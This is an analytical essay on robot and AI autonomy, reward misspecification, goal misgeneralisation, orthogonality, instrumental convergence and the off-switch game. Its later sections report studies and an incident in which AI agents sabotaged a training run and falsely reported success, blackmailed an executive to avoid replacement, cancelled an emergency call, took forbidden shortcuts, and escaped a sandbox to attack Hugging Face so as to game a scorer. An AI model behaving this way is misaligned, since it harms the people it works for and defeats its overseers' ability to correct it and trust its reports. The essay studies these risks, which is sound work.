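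*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scale that the computer scientist Bernard Zeigler proposed in 1990. A system at level 1 achieves objectives set by people. At level 2 it can adapt to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it can develop its own objectives. Adewumi and colleagues call an AI fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight, and they argue that nobody should allow this.

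Zeigler's levels describe what a machine can do, not how closely people supervise it. A level 1 machine can run unattended for months, and a level 3 machine could have someone checking its every action. Level 2 is also very broad, because adapting to surroundings includes both a vacuum cleaner steering around a chair and a household robot working out a new way to prevent falls.

### Who decides what

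An engineer decides a factory arm's goal, its method and every position it moves through. Once running, the arm needs nobody, but it makes no choices. A robot vacuum makes a few. Its owner decides when it should clean and its maker has decided what counts as a clean floor, but its program picks a route around whatever is lying there that day.

The operator of a teleoperated humanoid decides where it goes and what it picks up, even though the robot can look independent. Software typically handles only details such as balance. However, the operator does not always choose the task. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans a robot's work step by step and normally leaves the movements to another model. Google also tested it with a person controlling the robot's movements remotely while the model did the planning.

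The passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination, and the driving system chooses the lane, the speed and when to brake. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also employs remote staff who answer the taxis' requests for help. They give advice but do not steer, and only a response team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). When a machine advises a person, the person usually makes the final decision, but Waymo's chief safety officer told senators that the driving system keeps final authority over all decisions, as CleanTechnica (2026) reports.

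Driverless vehicles may be less independent of remote staff than their developers claim. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, questioned seven developers, and all of them said their systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Markey's office (2026) responds that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this.

Boston Dynamics used an AI model, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, to control its four-legged robot Spot as it tidied a living room. People wrote the to-do list, which included moving the shoes by the front door onto a rack. The model found the shoes in Spot's camera images and chose each action from a short list, such as going somewhere, taking a picture or grasping an object. Spot's own software then worked out how to move the legs and arm. If an action failed, perhaps because the gripper was already full, the model chose another. The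 engineers had not programmed the sequence of actions, but they had written the list, and the model could not add to it.

Claude had more freedom in the second phase of Project Fetch, which Anthropic ran in 2026. It worked out on its own how to connect to the robot dog and wrote the programs to control it. Claude completed four tasks in under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the earlier team that had Claude's help and 361 for the team without it, but it still could not fetch the ball. A researcher supervised Claude by approving its commands, though Claude decided what to propose. It also wrote about a thousand lines of code, which a person would struggle to check nearly that fast.

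### Whether a machine could change its goal

When engineers call a machine autonomous, they usually mean that it pursues a fixed goal without human guidance. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) considers this a weak notion of autonomy. Philosophers since Kant have used the word for the capacity to "give oneself the law", which includes deciding what to aim at. Totschnig argues that a future machine with a general understanding of the world could have that capacity and revise the goal it was given. He does not claim that anyone can build such a machine today.

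The usual objection is that a rational agent protects the goals it has. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine's final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paper clips as possible. If the machine considers switching to staples, it has to judge the switch by its present goal. It predicts that switching would lead to fewer paper clips, so it rejects the idea. The same reasoning applies to any final goal, because no higher goal could justify giving it up. People sometimes change what they live for, but defenders of the objection reply that evolution left people with competing drives and no true final goal.

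Totschnig answers that a machine's goal depends on how it understands the world, for two reasons. First, goals need interpretation. A machine making paper clips would have to decide whether a bent piece of wire still counts as one after it had used up all the paper and all the people who might use the clips, and its answer could change as it learned. Second, a machine with general understanding would know that a goal is worth pursuing only because of some value behind it. It would therefore ask what the paper clips were for, and might stop making them if it found no good answer.

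The point about interpretation is stronger, since any goal stated in words leaves some cases undecided. The point about values seems to assume its conclusion. A stamp collector can admit that stamps do not matter and keep collecting them. A machine could likewise understand that nothing justifies its goal and still pursue it, unless it already wanted its goals to be justified.

The computer scientist Louise Dennis reaches the same result more simply in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). Dennis points out that the objection works only for a perfect reasoner. A real machine has an imperfect model of the world, so it may do something that changes its goal without predicting the change. It also has limited time, and may have to use shortcuts instead of calculating which action serves its goal best. But Dennis disagrees with Totschnig about what full autonomy requires. A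 machine with the fixed goal of serving humanity might make paper clips until there were enough and then turn to something else. Most people would call it fully autonomous, even though its final goal had never changed.

Pär Segerdahl, a research ethicist at Uppsala University, suspects that participants in this debate are projecting human self-images onto future AI and arguing only about which image is correct (Segerdahl, 2022). His suspicion is reasonable, because nobody has observed a machine of the kind they describe. If Totschnig is right, people have less reason to fear a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, but they also cannot count on a machine to keep a good goal they give it.

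### Lovelace's objection

An older objection is that machines do not really choose anything, because they only do what people tell them. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace made this point in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. Warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" (reprinted in *Ada Lovelace*, 2012).

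Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace that machines often surprised him. He thought people who denied this were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict the next answer from studying earlier ones. This reply is not enough by itself, because Turing had written every instruction in the program, and Lovelace could say that it did exactly what he had ordered.

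Turing's discussion of learning is a better answer. He proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, partly with signals that made it more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also explained that a machine that always followed fixed rules could still learn, because its rules for learning could stay the same while the rules it learned changed.

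When developers train a robot today, they generally choose the examples and how to score the results, but not which of the successful methods the robot learns. Suppose they reward a simulated robot for putting a cup on a shelf. After one round of training, it might lift the cup by the handle, and after another it might pinch the rim. Both methods earn the full reward, and the developers chose neither. Turing likewise remarked that a very large number of behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher.

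So a robot's behaviour follows from what people did, as Lovelace's objection requires, but those people may not have wanted that behaviour or known how to order it. In April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio drove into standing water and ended up in a creek. According to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026), Waymo's system would slow down for a flooded road but not necessarily stop. The taxi's design and training led it into the water, though nobody at Waymo had told it to drive into a flood.

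### Why owners remove human direction

The most obvious reason for companies to make robots more independent is the cost of labour. Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles giving over 400,000 rides a week. That is one member of staff for about 43 vehicles, whereas an ordinary taxi needs a driver whenever it is working. Driverless vehicles still require some labour, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the remote workers behind driverless cars and trucks as a "small army". The cost of these workers gives companies a reason to build vehicles that need help less often.

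Human direction can also be too slow. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 17 metres in a second, and a remote driver would need part of that second just to receive the video. Hansen and Xu write that robots need to respond in under a second to operate safely. In Google's tests, their model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and restarted it once the area was clear, so the machine determined both when to stop and when it was safe to continue.

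Sometimes a robot cannot reach anyone, and one that has to wait for permission is then useless. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel to Mars, and thick rock or deliberate jamming can cut off a robot on Earth. Even with a working connection, staff may be too busy to answer. When a power cut disabled traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis asked remote staff at the same time to confirm how to cross junctions. SFist reports that taxis stalled in traffic and that Waymo said its staff were overwhelmed. Waymo could hire more staff or let its taxis cross without asking, and the second option costs less.

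Competition strengthens all these incentives. If one company pays someone to approve each robot's actions and its rival does not, the rival can charge less and work faster. The cautious company may then have to drop the approvals too, even if its managers would prefer to keep people in charge.

Safety can be another reason to reduce human direction. Waymo claims that its taxis cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. If that is correct, keeping a person at the wheel would lead to more road deaths, and a regulator who cared only about preventing them would want less human direction.

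### What holds autonomy back

The main obstacle is reliability. Hansen and Xu report that their model was right only 57.4% of the time when judging which fifth of a task a robot had reached, though it did better than competing models. A robot that often misjudges its own progress still needs someone to check on it.

Waymo's taxis do well in ordinary traffic but have had trouble with unusual situations. In November 2026, California barred them from its freeways after several entered active construction zones, and Waymo suspended freeway driving across the United States. It also issued recalls over closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes another incident, in which a police car with its lights on was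 weaving across every lane to slow the traffic. Human drivers usually see that they should stay behind, but the taxi tried to overtake.

Companies can correct some of these faults quickly. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo had given all 3,791 affected vehicles an interim update by the day of the first flooding incident the article lists. Other faults persist after an attempted fix. Waymo taxis kept passing stopped school buses, with most of the violations coming after the company had installed its remedy, and federal investigators are examining why.

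Liability also discourages companies from letting robots act without supervision, because a company that removes the driver also removes a person who might have shared the blame. This should be a strong deterrent for Waymo, which develops the driving system and owns the fleet, but it may be weaker for a firm that sells household robots if the firm can persuade a court that the family should have supervised the robot.

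Regulators can require humans to direct machines, and they can also ban machines that work badly without human direction. Markey plans legislation on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need and how much delay their connection may have. His rules would probably improve human help, but they would also make it more expensive, which would give companies another reason to do without it.

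### Why choosing the means is enough

Some writers think the risks from human-level robots don't matter until machines can set their own goals. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, the historian Michael Bess presents a choice between a machine with rigid limits, which people can control, and a truly autonomous one, which would eventually find a way around any safeguard. The philosopher Michael Wheeler describes a similar intuition, that the threat arises only once a machine is a fully autonomous agent.

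The household robot that hid the grandfather's walking frame is a counterexample. Its goal was always to keep recorded accidents low, and the harm came from how it pursued that goal. This required only a wide range of possible actions and owners who had stopped checking what it did. Adewumi and colleagues accept a version of this point, although their main concern is level 3. They hold that autonomous weapons at level 2 would be enough to pose an existential threat if they lacked responsible human oversight.

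A fixed goal could even make matters worse. If the objection to Totschnig is correct, a machine has a reason to keep a bad goal that it might abandon if it could reconsider its goals. Premise 2 therefore requires only that people let robots choose their means without constant direction, whether or not the objection is correct. Passengers in driverless taxis already accept this for one narrow task. A taxi can do little besides steer, brake and speed up. A household robot that can lift a man, order his medicine and edit its own log has many more options, so its owners would have to check far more decisions every day to keep control of it.

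## How a robot could come to act against its makers' interests

A robot that chooses how to pursue its goal can do harm even when everyone approved the goal. Whether it has acted against its makers' interests depends on what the makers wanted, which may differ from what its owner or a neighbour wanted.

### Whose interests

The firm that builds a household robot may want it to recommend the firm's overpriced spare parts, at the owners' expense. The parents who own the robot may want the grandfather to stay indoors, while he would rather walk to the pub. If the robot plays his brass-band records at midnight, it pleases him but disturbs the neighbours. The firm may also want its robots to run power stations because the contracts are valuable, even if humanity would be safer with people in charge.

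Because of such conflicts, it helps to define alignment relative to a party. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) defines a system as aligned to a person or group if it pursues the objectives they intend. The robot that recommends overpriced parts is aligned to its maker but misaligned to its owners, so it is not an example of premise 3.

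Sometimes people's interests conflict, and a machine has to act against one of them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which an AI agent works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company. The files record a $35,000 transfer to Marcus, and he asks the agent to send the investors notices with a final figure that leaves it out. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the notices and later removed the transfer from the accounts. In another, it warned the investors while Marcus was away, although he had told it to take no further action.

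In premise 3, the conflict is with the makers' interests because the makers choose the robot's training and can change it. If even they cannot give a robot the goals they intended, owners and bystanders are less likely to succeed.

### Malfunction, hijacking and refusal

A robot can injure someone through a malfunction, without pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. Suppose the force sensor in its hand sticks at zero, so the controller keeps tightening the grip on a person's wrist. If someone frees the wrist, the robot does not try to grab it again, whereas a robot whose goal was to injure the person would look for another way to do so. The Waymo taxi that ended up in a creek had the same general kind of fault, since its system was not trying to reach water.

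An outsider who breaks into a robot's software can also turn it against its makers, but the robot then serves the outsider's goals, and the remedy is better security.

A robot may refuse an order on principle. If parents tell their household robot to lock the grandfather in his bedroom, it might decline because its makers trained it not to imprison people. It is then defying its owners but doing what its makers intended. It could also refuse an order from its makers, perhaps rightly, but if it refuses openly, they at least know that it won't obey.

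An AI that objects to its instructions on principle can go on to sabotage the work and hide it. Lynch and colleagues placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI laboratory where it had objected to an experiment that would train a model to lose some of its capacity for introspection. Gemini argued that the model could then no longer withdraw its consent, but the project leader overruled it. In the run that the researchers describe most fully, Gemini replaced the contents of a file needed for the experiment with zeros, so that the training would appear to succeed without removing any of that capacity. It then reported that the training had run normally, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked pointed questions.

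Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Eleven other models intervened secretly once in a combined 220 runs, though many of them stopped or altered the work without permission and told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would bring out bad behaviour, partly by testing them on Gemini, so the rates are not a fair comparison of the models. No developer intends an agent to falsify its work reports, whether or not the objection is sound, so the secret interventions fit premise 3, whereas a refusal would not have.

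Malfunction, hijacking and open refusal therefore do not support premise 3. The premise depends on two other causes. The makers may specify the wrong goal, or they may specify the right goal and the robot may learn a different one.

### When people specify the wrong goal

The classic warning about badly specified goals comes from *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Wiener compared machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation when a factory machine kills his son. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner may go bankrupt before he learns he should have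 stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener was more worried about war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so the armed forces would have to use war games, and the machine would learn to win by their rules. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but destroy the country. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

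A robot vacuum cleaner makes the mechanism easy to follow. Suppose its makers want a clean room and give it 10 points for each roomful of dirt it collects. The robot runs for an hour, and the first cleaning takes 20 minutes. If it then stops, it has:

10 points

But it could also empty its bin on the carpet and collect the dirt again. That takes only 10 minutes because the dirt is now in one heap, so it can do this four times in the remaining 40 minutes:

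10 + (4 × 10) = 50 points

A cleaning robot that earns points for collecting dirt can learn, without any cunning, to spill the dirt and collect it again. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, a program varies the robot's behaviour and strengthens whatever earns more points. Suppose the robot accidentally tips over, spills its bin, collects the dirt a second time and scores 20 points instead of 10. The training then makes spilling a little more likely. After enough rounds, the robot spills on purpose, in the sense that it will find another way to empty the bin if someone tapes the lid shut.

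The makers can change the score. They might award 10 points if a camera shows a clean floor at six o'clock, but the robot could then earn the points by keeping the children out of the room all afternoon or by pushing a chair in front of the dirt. OpenAI and DeepMind had a similar problem in 2017, when they trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball using the judgements of people who watched it on video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers noticed and added visual cues to help people judge depth. Such corrections depend on somebody noticing the problem, which is harder when the robot appears to have succeeded.

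### When training teaches the wrong goal

A robot can learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards exactly the right thing, because training tests it only in the situations that come up. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies on the way to a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play it, giving 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

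Getting the coin and running to the far right therefore earned the same points. To find out which goal the program had learned, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The program could still run, jump and avoid enemies, but it missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the program's skill carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

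When a goal is badly specified, a robot can score well by doing something its makers don't want. The vacuum cleaner that spills its bin earns more points than one that simply cleans, because the scoring rule is wrong. The CoinRun program has a different fault. It earns nothing when it runs past the coin, so its scoring rule was correct, but it learned the wrong goal from it.

This particular fault is easy to correct. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a separate paper from 2022, repeats the experiment and reports that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that its training method produces the right goal without any further points in the new levels. Both remedies were possible because the researchers knew that the coin's position was the problem. The makers of a household robot might train it to take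 medicine to an old man who sits in a green armchair in every recording. They may not discover that it has learned to take the medicine to the armchair until a grandchild is sitting there. The recordings may contain thousands of other coincidences that nobody has thought of.

### Why written laws do not settle the matter

An obvious response is to give robots laws they must never break. Isaac Asimov set out three such laws in his short story *Runaround* (1942). A robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that breaks the first law. It must protect itself unless that breaks either of the first two.

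In the story, two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Speedy doesn't come back, and they find him circling the selenium pool. One of the men had given the order casually, so it had little force, and the manufacturer had strengthened Speedy's self-protection because he was expensive. When Speedy approaches a danger near the pool, self-protection drives him away, and when he retreats, the order draws him back, so he circles at the distance where the two are equal. The men will die without the selenium, but Speedy doesn't know that, so the first law has no effect. One of them walks out into the heat to put himself in visible danger, and Speedy rescues him.

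The trouble comes from how Speedy's makers turned three sentences into a mechanism, not from a malfunction or a wish to disobey. As written, the second law always outranks the third, but in the machine each law has a strength that varies with the circumstances. Real engineers would face a similar problem with every word of the laws. A robot that must not injure people needs some way to compute whether an injection, a haircut or a frank remark about someone's drinking is an injury, and its makers could specify that computation badly.

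With foundation models, training also has to instill the laws. Anthropic's written constitution for its Claude models includes instructions not to sabotage work secretly and to behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. A developer can train a model on such a document and reward it for complying. But if every rewarded example is one that a developer could check, a model that always follows the rules earns the same reward as one that follows them only when someone can check, much as reaching the coin and reaching the wall earned the same reward.

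### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If it is true, making robots more intelligent won't necessarily solve this problem, though many people expect a very clever robot to realise that the old man matters and the armchair doesn't. The name comes from geometry, where two axes are orthogonal if they are at right angles, so that a point's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other.

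Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is skill at finding means to ends, and that skill doesn't determine which ends a robot pursues. A program that searches for good chess moves would search just as well for moves that lose as quickly as possible if someone reversed the sign of its score. A more intelligent household robot would understand better what the family wanted, but it wouldn't necessarily have that as its goal, just as a con artist can understand his victims well without wanting to help them.

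The orthogonality thesis is easy to overstate. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for defending the weak claim that a clever machine could have a terrible goal and then relying on the stronger claim that it probably would. The criticism is fair, because developers don't pick goals at random. They train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which must make some goals far more likely than others. The thesis implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals, but the probability of a terrible goal depends on how well the training works.

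### Fetching the coffee

A second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why a robot with a harmless-looking goal might still be dangerous. An instrumental goal is one that a machine pursues only as a means to its final goal. The thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent machines will tend to pursue certain instrumental goals almost whatever their final goals are, because these would help with almost any final goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives self-preservation, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources as examples, and adds that a machine would usually also protect its final goal from change. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed the thesis in 2008, and Bostrom developed it.

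*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) discusses Omohundro's example of a machine whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to get more. It also has a reason to secure a supply of electricity, which computers need, and to preserve itself, since it cannot play if it no longer exists. None of these aims is written into its program, and none is specific to chess.

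Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has an even simpler example in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on because "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the robot succeeds 99% of the time if it keeps running, and there is a 5% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. Its chances of delivering the coffee are:

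If it leaves the switch alone: 0.95 × 0.99 = 94%

If it disables the switch first: 99%

A robot whose only goal is coffee disables its off switch because being switched off would make coffee less likely. It has no fear of death, and would let someone switch it off if that made coffee more likely.

Instrumental convergence depends on a robot's goals and circumstances, so it does not show that every capable robot will seize whatever it can. In this example, the robot gains five percentage points from disabling the switch and at most one more from everything else it could do, so it has very little reason to take over a power station. It would have a much stronger reason if its goal had no natural end, such as making as many bottles as possible or keeping a household free of accidents for ever. It would have no such reason if its goal included enough respect for the person at the switch.

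### Whether machines would want to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the psychologist Steven Pinker think people with such fears are projecting human psychology onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that humans and other social animals seek dominance because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Intelligence evolved alongside that drive in humans, but either can exist without the other. Robots will not evolve by competing for mates and territory, so they will have no such drive unless engineers build it in. Pinker argues much the same in *Enlightenment Now* (2018).

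A machine has only the goals that its design and training produce. This is a good answer to *R.U.R.*, in which the robot Radius announces that he wants to be master over people. It also undermines Wiener's argument that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. Wiener pointed to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters, but those slaves had lives and wishes of their own before anyone enslaved them.

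The argument is weaker against instrumental convergence, because Russell's coffee robot has no drive to dominate either. Bostrom agrees with LeCun about machine psychology but draws the opposite conclusion. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes him as saying that an artificial mind need not care about reputation, group loyalty or any of the other things social animals care about. Those motives include some that make people cooperate, so a machine without them would lack some of our restraints as well as our ambition.

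LeCun and Pinker's second, stronger argument is that engineers would take precautions. LeCun says they would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Pinker says they test things before releasing them, and adds that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would hardly be stupid enough to misread a simple request. Here Pinker confuses knowing what people meant with pursuing it. The rest of the argument depends on how well engineers can specify safeguards and detect bad goals in time. Aviation gives the optimists some support, since engineers learned from crashes and made flying very safe. But a model, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when it is being inspected.

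### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the way the standard argument combines two claims. The first is that people could not control a superintelligent machine, one that greatly exceeds human thinking in nearly every field. The second is orthogonality, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims but think "intelligence" means something different in each. Orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. A machine beyond human control would need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to ask whether an end is worth pursuing.

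Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier, and it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent could not also think that some things are more important than winning. They write that "the line seems to be arbitrary" if it can have the first thought but not the second.

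Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replies that the machine could have both thoughts but, like Bostrom's paper-clip maker, would judge them by the goal it has. If its only goal is to win at the board game Go, killing everyone is not bad by that measure, and greater intelligence only makes the machine better at rejecting the claim that it is. A biologist once asked Häggström why the paper-clip maker could not adopt a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paper clips until you find a worthier goal" from the start.

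If, as that answer implies, every change of goal proves that the machine had a different goal all along, no machine could ever be a counterexample, and the theory is of little use for predicting what real machines will do. Häggström also leaves open whether there are moral truths that hold regardless of anyone's goals. If there are, a superintelligent machine might discover them, but it would act on them only if they also motivated it.

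Premise 3 does not depend on the outcome, because Müller and Cannon grant that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage. The robot that hid the walking frame needs only that kind of intelligence. If they are right, their objection applies to premise 5, because the machines most able to take over the world would also be the most able to reconsider whether they should.

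### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent reads that an executive called Kyle is about to replace it with another model and is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

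*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes two further scenarios. In one, the employer adopts a new direction that conflicts with the agent's goal, and an apparent competitor asks the agent for confidential plans. Every model leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%. In the other, Kyle is trapped in a server room that is running out of oxygen, and the agent can cancel the call to the emergency services. The models cancelled the call in about 60% of runs on average, though Anthropic called this scenario deliberately extreme. When nothing threatened the agents or their goals, they behaved almost perfectly, with one leak in a hundred samples from a single model.

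The comparison with the unthreatened agents is the study's best evidence, because it suggests that the threat caused the behaviour. But the set-up was very artificial. Anthropic wrote the emails so that honest persuasion appeared hopeless, and put evidence of an affair where the agent would find it. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might continue the story as a thriller writer would. Salib points out that the models misbehaved less when they suspected a test, and infers that they might behave worse in real life. That is possible, but a model may suspect a test when a scene looks too neat, and those scenes may differ in other ways that affect behaviour.

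*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on ordinary computer jobs rather than dramatic scenarios. The jobs included submitting a program before a deadline and keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget. In most versions, written rules forbade the shortcut. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases, and the rate for the other eight was about 2%.

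Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical made no comparable difference. This fits the coffee robot's reasoning better than it fits a drive to dominate, since a shortcut is most useful to an agent that cannot reach its goal any other way. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to have shown strategic planning against human interests, and a model might break a rule because it has learned to keep trying things until something works.

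Developers can also reduce the behaviour they know about. Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, write that the company has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They ran the Gemini experiment to look for failures that those tests did not cover.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software when a large number of them escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents got onto the internet and compromised both Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research systems. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. No outsider had hijacked them, and the attack harmed their maker as well as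 Hugging Face.

METR had investigators at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents, each of which had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", to prove it. The agents should have had no contact with one another, but they exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 joined an attack. Many of those looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test.

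The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would check the record of their actions and disqualify them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. But OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

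The agents' apparent motive was therefore closer to the vacuum cleaner's than to Radius's. They sought a passing score by means that defeated the purpose of the test. They acquired passwords, access and allies along the way, as instrumental convergence would predict, without having to be given a wish for power. Many of them could not pass honestly, as in Wiedermann-Möller's most productive condition. But not all of their behaviour can be explained as each agent maximising its own score, because some ruined their own chances in experiments that would help the others.

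METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. This bears on Müller and Cannon's question, since the agents could evidently make the moral judgment and it did not stop them. One agent declined to take part after reasoning that the uploads to Hugging Face were malicious.

These findings rest partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced their behaviour. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which it says are often unreliable. It did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company rewarded the wrong thing or rewarded the right thing and the model still learned an unintended goal. These two causes are much harder to separate in a model with billions of weights than in a vacuum cleaner or a video game.

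### From software agents to robots

All of these agents worked with text and computer commands, and none had a body. Even for software, the evidence is incomplete. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as deception, self-preservation and the exploitation of scoring errors, in systems available up to mid-2025. They judge loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points that way but has serious weaknesses. This is not an estimate of probability. They could not confidently extend any study's results to real use, and the shutdown experiments discussed under the next premise have the same problem. The Hugging Face incident came later and took place on real systems, although it began inside a test.

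The findings apply most directly to robots that plan with the same kind of model. Gemini already chooses the actions of Boston Dynamics' Spot, and GPT-6 Astra has controlled a simulated household robot. A model that submits a false report about a training run could presumably submit one about a fall in the bathroom, which would require no dexterity. Physical schemes are much harder, because a robot that drops one plate in five is too unreliable to carry out a secret plan of forty steps, and people can see what it is doing.

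Many of the models that produce a robot's movements learn by copying recordings of people at work, so they are unlikely to learn that spilling the dirt earns more points. They can still learn the wrong goal, such as going to the armchair rather than to the old man who sits in it. Goal misgeneralisation therefore applies to these models more surely than bad specification does. That could change as developers add more reinforcement learning, which rewards robots for results and so also rewards them for exploiting loopholes.

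Researchers could test some of this inexpensively. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues got their clearest result by blocking the honest way to finish a job, and researchers could do the same with a robot that tidies a living room. They could lock the cupboard where the shoes belong, ask the robot to put the shoes away, and compare what it reports with where the shoes are.

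## Whether such a robot could be switched off

People who first hear the argument often reply that someone could simply pull the plug. Turing also imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" in a 1951 radio talk. For most machines today, the reply is correct. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero has no information about its off switch and cannot interfere with it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want.

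The robot in premise 4 can recognise a person walking towards its switch and can intervene. Russell's coffee robot would also have a reason to intervene, but it was certain that only coffee mattered. Russell and three colleagues asked whether a robot that was unsure what people wanted would leave its switch alone.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the situation as a game between one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action, such as throwing out the old newspapers in the grandfather's room. The value of the action to the person is *u*, which is negative if the action would do harm. The robot's only goal is to produce as much value for the person as possible, but while the person knows *u*, the robot has only probabilities for what it might be.

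The robot can act at once and bypass the switch. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

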